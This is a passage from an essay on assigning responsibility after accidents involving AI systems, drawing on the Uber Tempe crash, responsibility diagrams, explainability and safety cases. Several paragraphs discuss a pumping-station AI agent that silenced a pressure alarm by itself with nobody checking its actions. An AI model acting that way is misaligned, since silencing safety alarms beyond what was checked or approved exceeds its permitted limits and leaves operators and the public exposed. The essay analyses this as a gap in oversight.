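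Some philosophers have suggested that responsibility gaps could be good because they spare people unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues disagree, arguing that leaving responsibility unclear exposes people to unfair blame and makes it harder to learn from mistakes.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for an accident and so protecting the technology and its maker, despite having had little control over what happened. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Ryan and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the liability sink, using the example of a doctor with an AI adviser. Much like the captain of the cargo aircraft, the doctor could be blamed for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice.

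After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber's own failures also contributed to the crash.

To make such things easier to see, Ryan and colleagues draw diagrams that connect each person, organisation or AI system to its tasks. They draw one diagram of the plan and another of what went wrong. For Tempe, the main results were as follows:

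| | Task | What went wrong | Kind of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | The warning came late | Causal only |
| Operator | Watch the road and step in | She didn't watch enough and stepped in late | Answerable, and criminally liable |
| Uber | Assess risks and monitor operators | It did too little of both | Answerable |
| Pedestrian | Avoid collisions | She crossed away from a crosswalk | Causal (answerable if she had survived) |

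The diagrams also include the regulator, NHTSA, because the NTSB had criticised its weak control over testing.

The entry for Uber names no individual at the company. When hundreds of people contribute to a product, it can be hard to say who should answer for it, which is known as the *problem of many hands*. Ryan and colleagues cite an analysis that found Uber's staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. An engineer might justify a poor risk assessment by pointing to that pressure, and whoever applied the pressure should then answer for doing so.

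The diagrams are probably most useful before an accident. Ryan and colleagues also drew them for a tool that predicts whether people with diabetes will develop complications, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. Poorer patients had more gaps in their records, so the tool might work less well for them. Staff at many clinics had created those records over many years, and nobody could identify everyone responsible for the gaps. The developers could still add tasks to reduce the effect of the gaps and decide who should do them.

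A diagram of the pumping station would have shown that the supplier built the agent, the manager told it to ignore nuisance alarms, and nobody was assigned to check the alarms it silenced. The company could have noticed this gap without knowing anything about how the agent worked.

### Splitting the duty

The people who can find out what caused a decision are often not the people who should justify it. The duty to give reasons could therefore be split between investigators, who would have to explain the cause, and the organisation that deployed the system, which would have to justify the decision.

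McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) give some support to this idea in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. They point out that methods such as feature attribution can show which inputs mattered to an output, but not whether they were good reasons for it. An input matters because relying on it gave accurate results in training, and people chose the training data and the measure of success. For example, the developers of a driverless vehicle may accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer pedestrians, and they can defend that choice even though the vehicle can't. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also put more weight on whether people can justify an AI system's decisions than on whether they can explain them, in *Justifiability and AI*.

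After the van's crash, investigators would report that it had braked for the shadow. The company would explain why it had set the braking score where it did, what tests it had run for false alarms, and why it had left out the radar. The driver would get both accounts, and neither would require the van to describe itself.

Robbins gives the example of a chess player who picks a move because it makes the board look balanced, and it happens to be the best move available. The move was justified, but nobody should take this player's advice. Similarly, an algorithm might correctly flag someone as dangerous, but do so because of the person's race. If an organisation has to justify only the outcome, it can use facts that had nothing to do with the decision. For example, the van's maker could justify the braking by pointing to the loose wheel bouncing towards the road, while its vans kept braking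 for shadows.

The reply is that the company should have to justify using a van that makes decisions in the way the investigators found, not just this one instance of braking. The loose wheel is then irrelevant, because the van braked at a good moment only by luck. The company would have to show that it had taken reasonable care to look for faults like this in how the vans make decisions, and that keeping them on the road is acceptable. The chess player would fail the same test, since one good move doesn't justify choosing moves by how the board looks.

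This reply works only if the two accounts come from different people. Anthropic published its first explanation of its own incidents in good faith and still had to withdraw it. A company with more to hide could choose a cause that is easy to justify. It would also help if the company wrote its justification before the accident. Developers of safety-critical systems already do this in a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Investigators can compare the safety case with what they find, and the company can't adapt it to the outcome.

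Sometimes investigators won't find the cause. The reruns of the pumping-station agent, for example, couldn't show whether it had silenced the alarm because of the maintenance note. The water company would have to justify relying on an agent whose decision nobody could explain. It could use London's argument if it had good evidence that the agent handled alarms more reliably than its engineers did. Without such evidence, the company would have had little justification for letting the agent silence a pressure alarm by itself.
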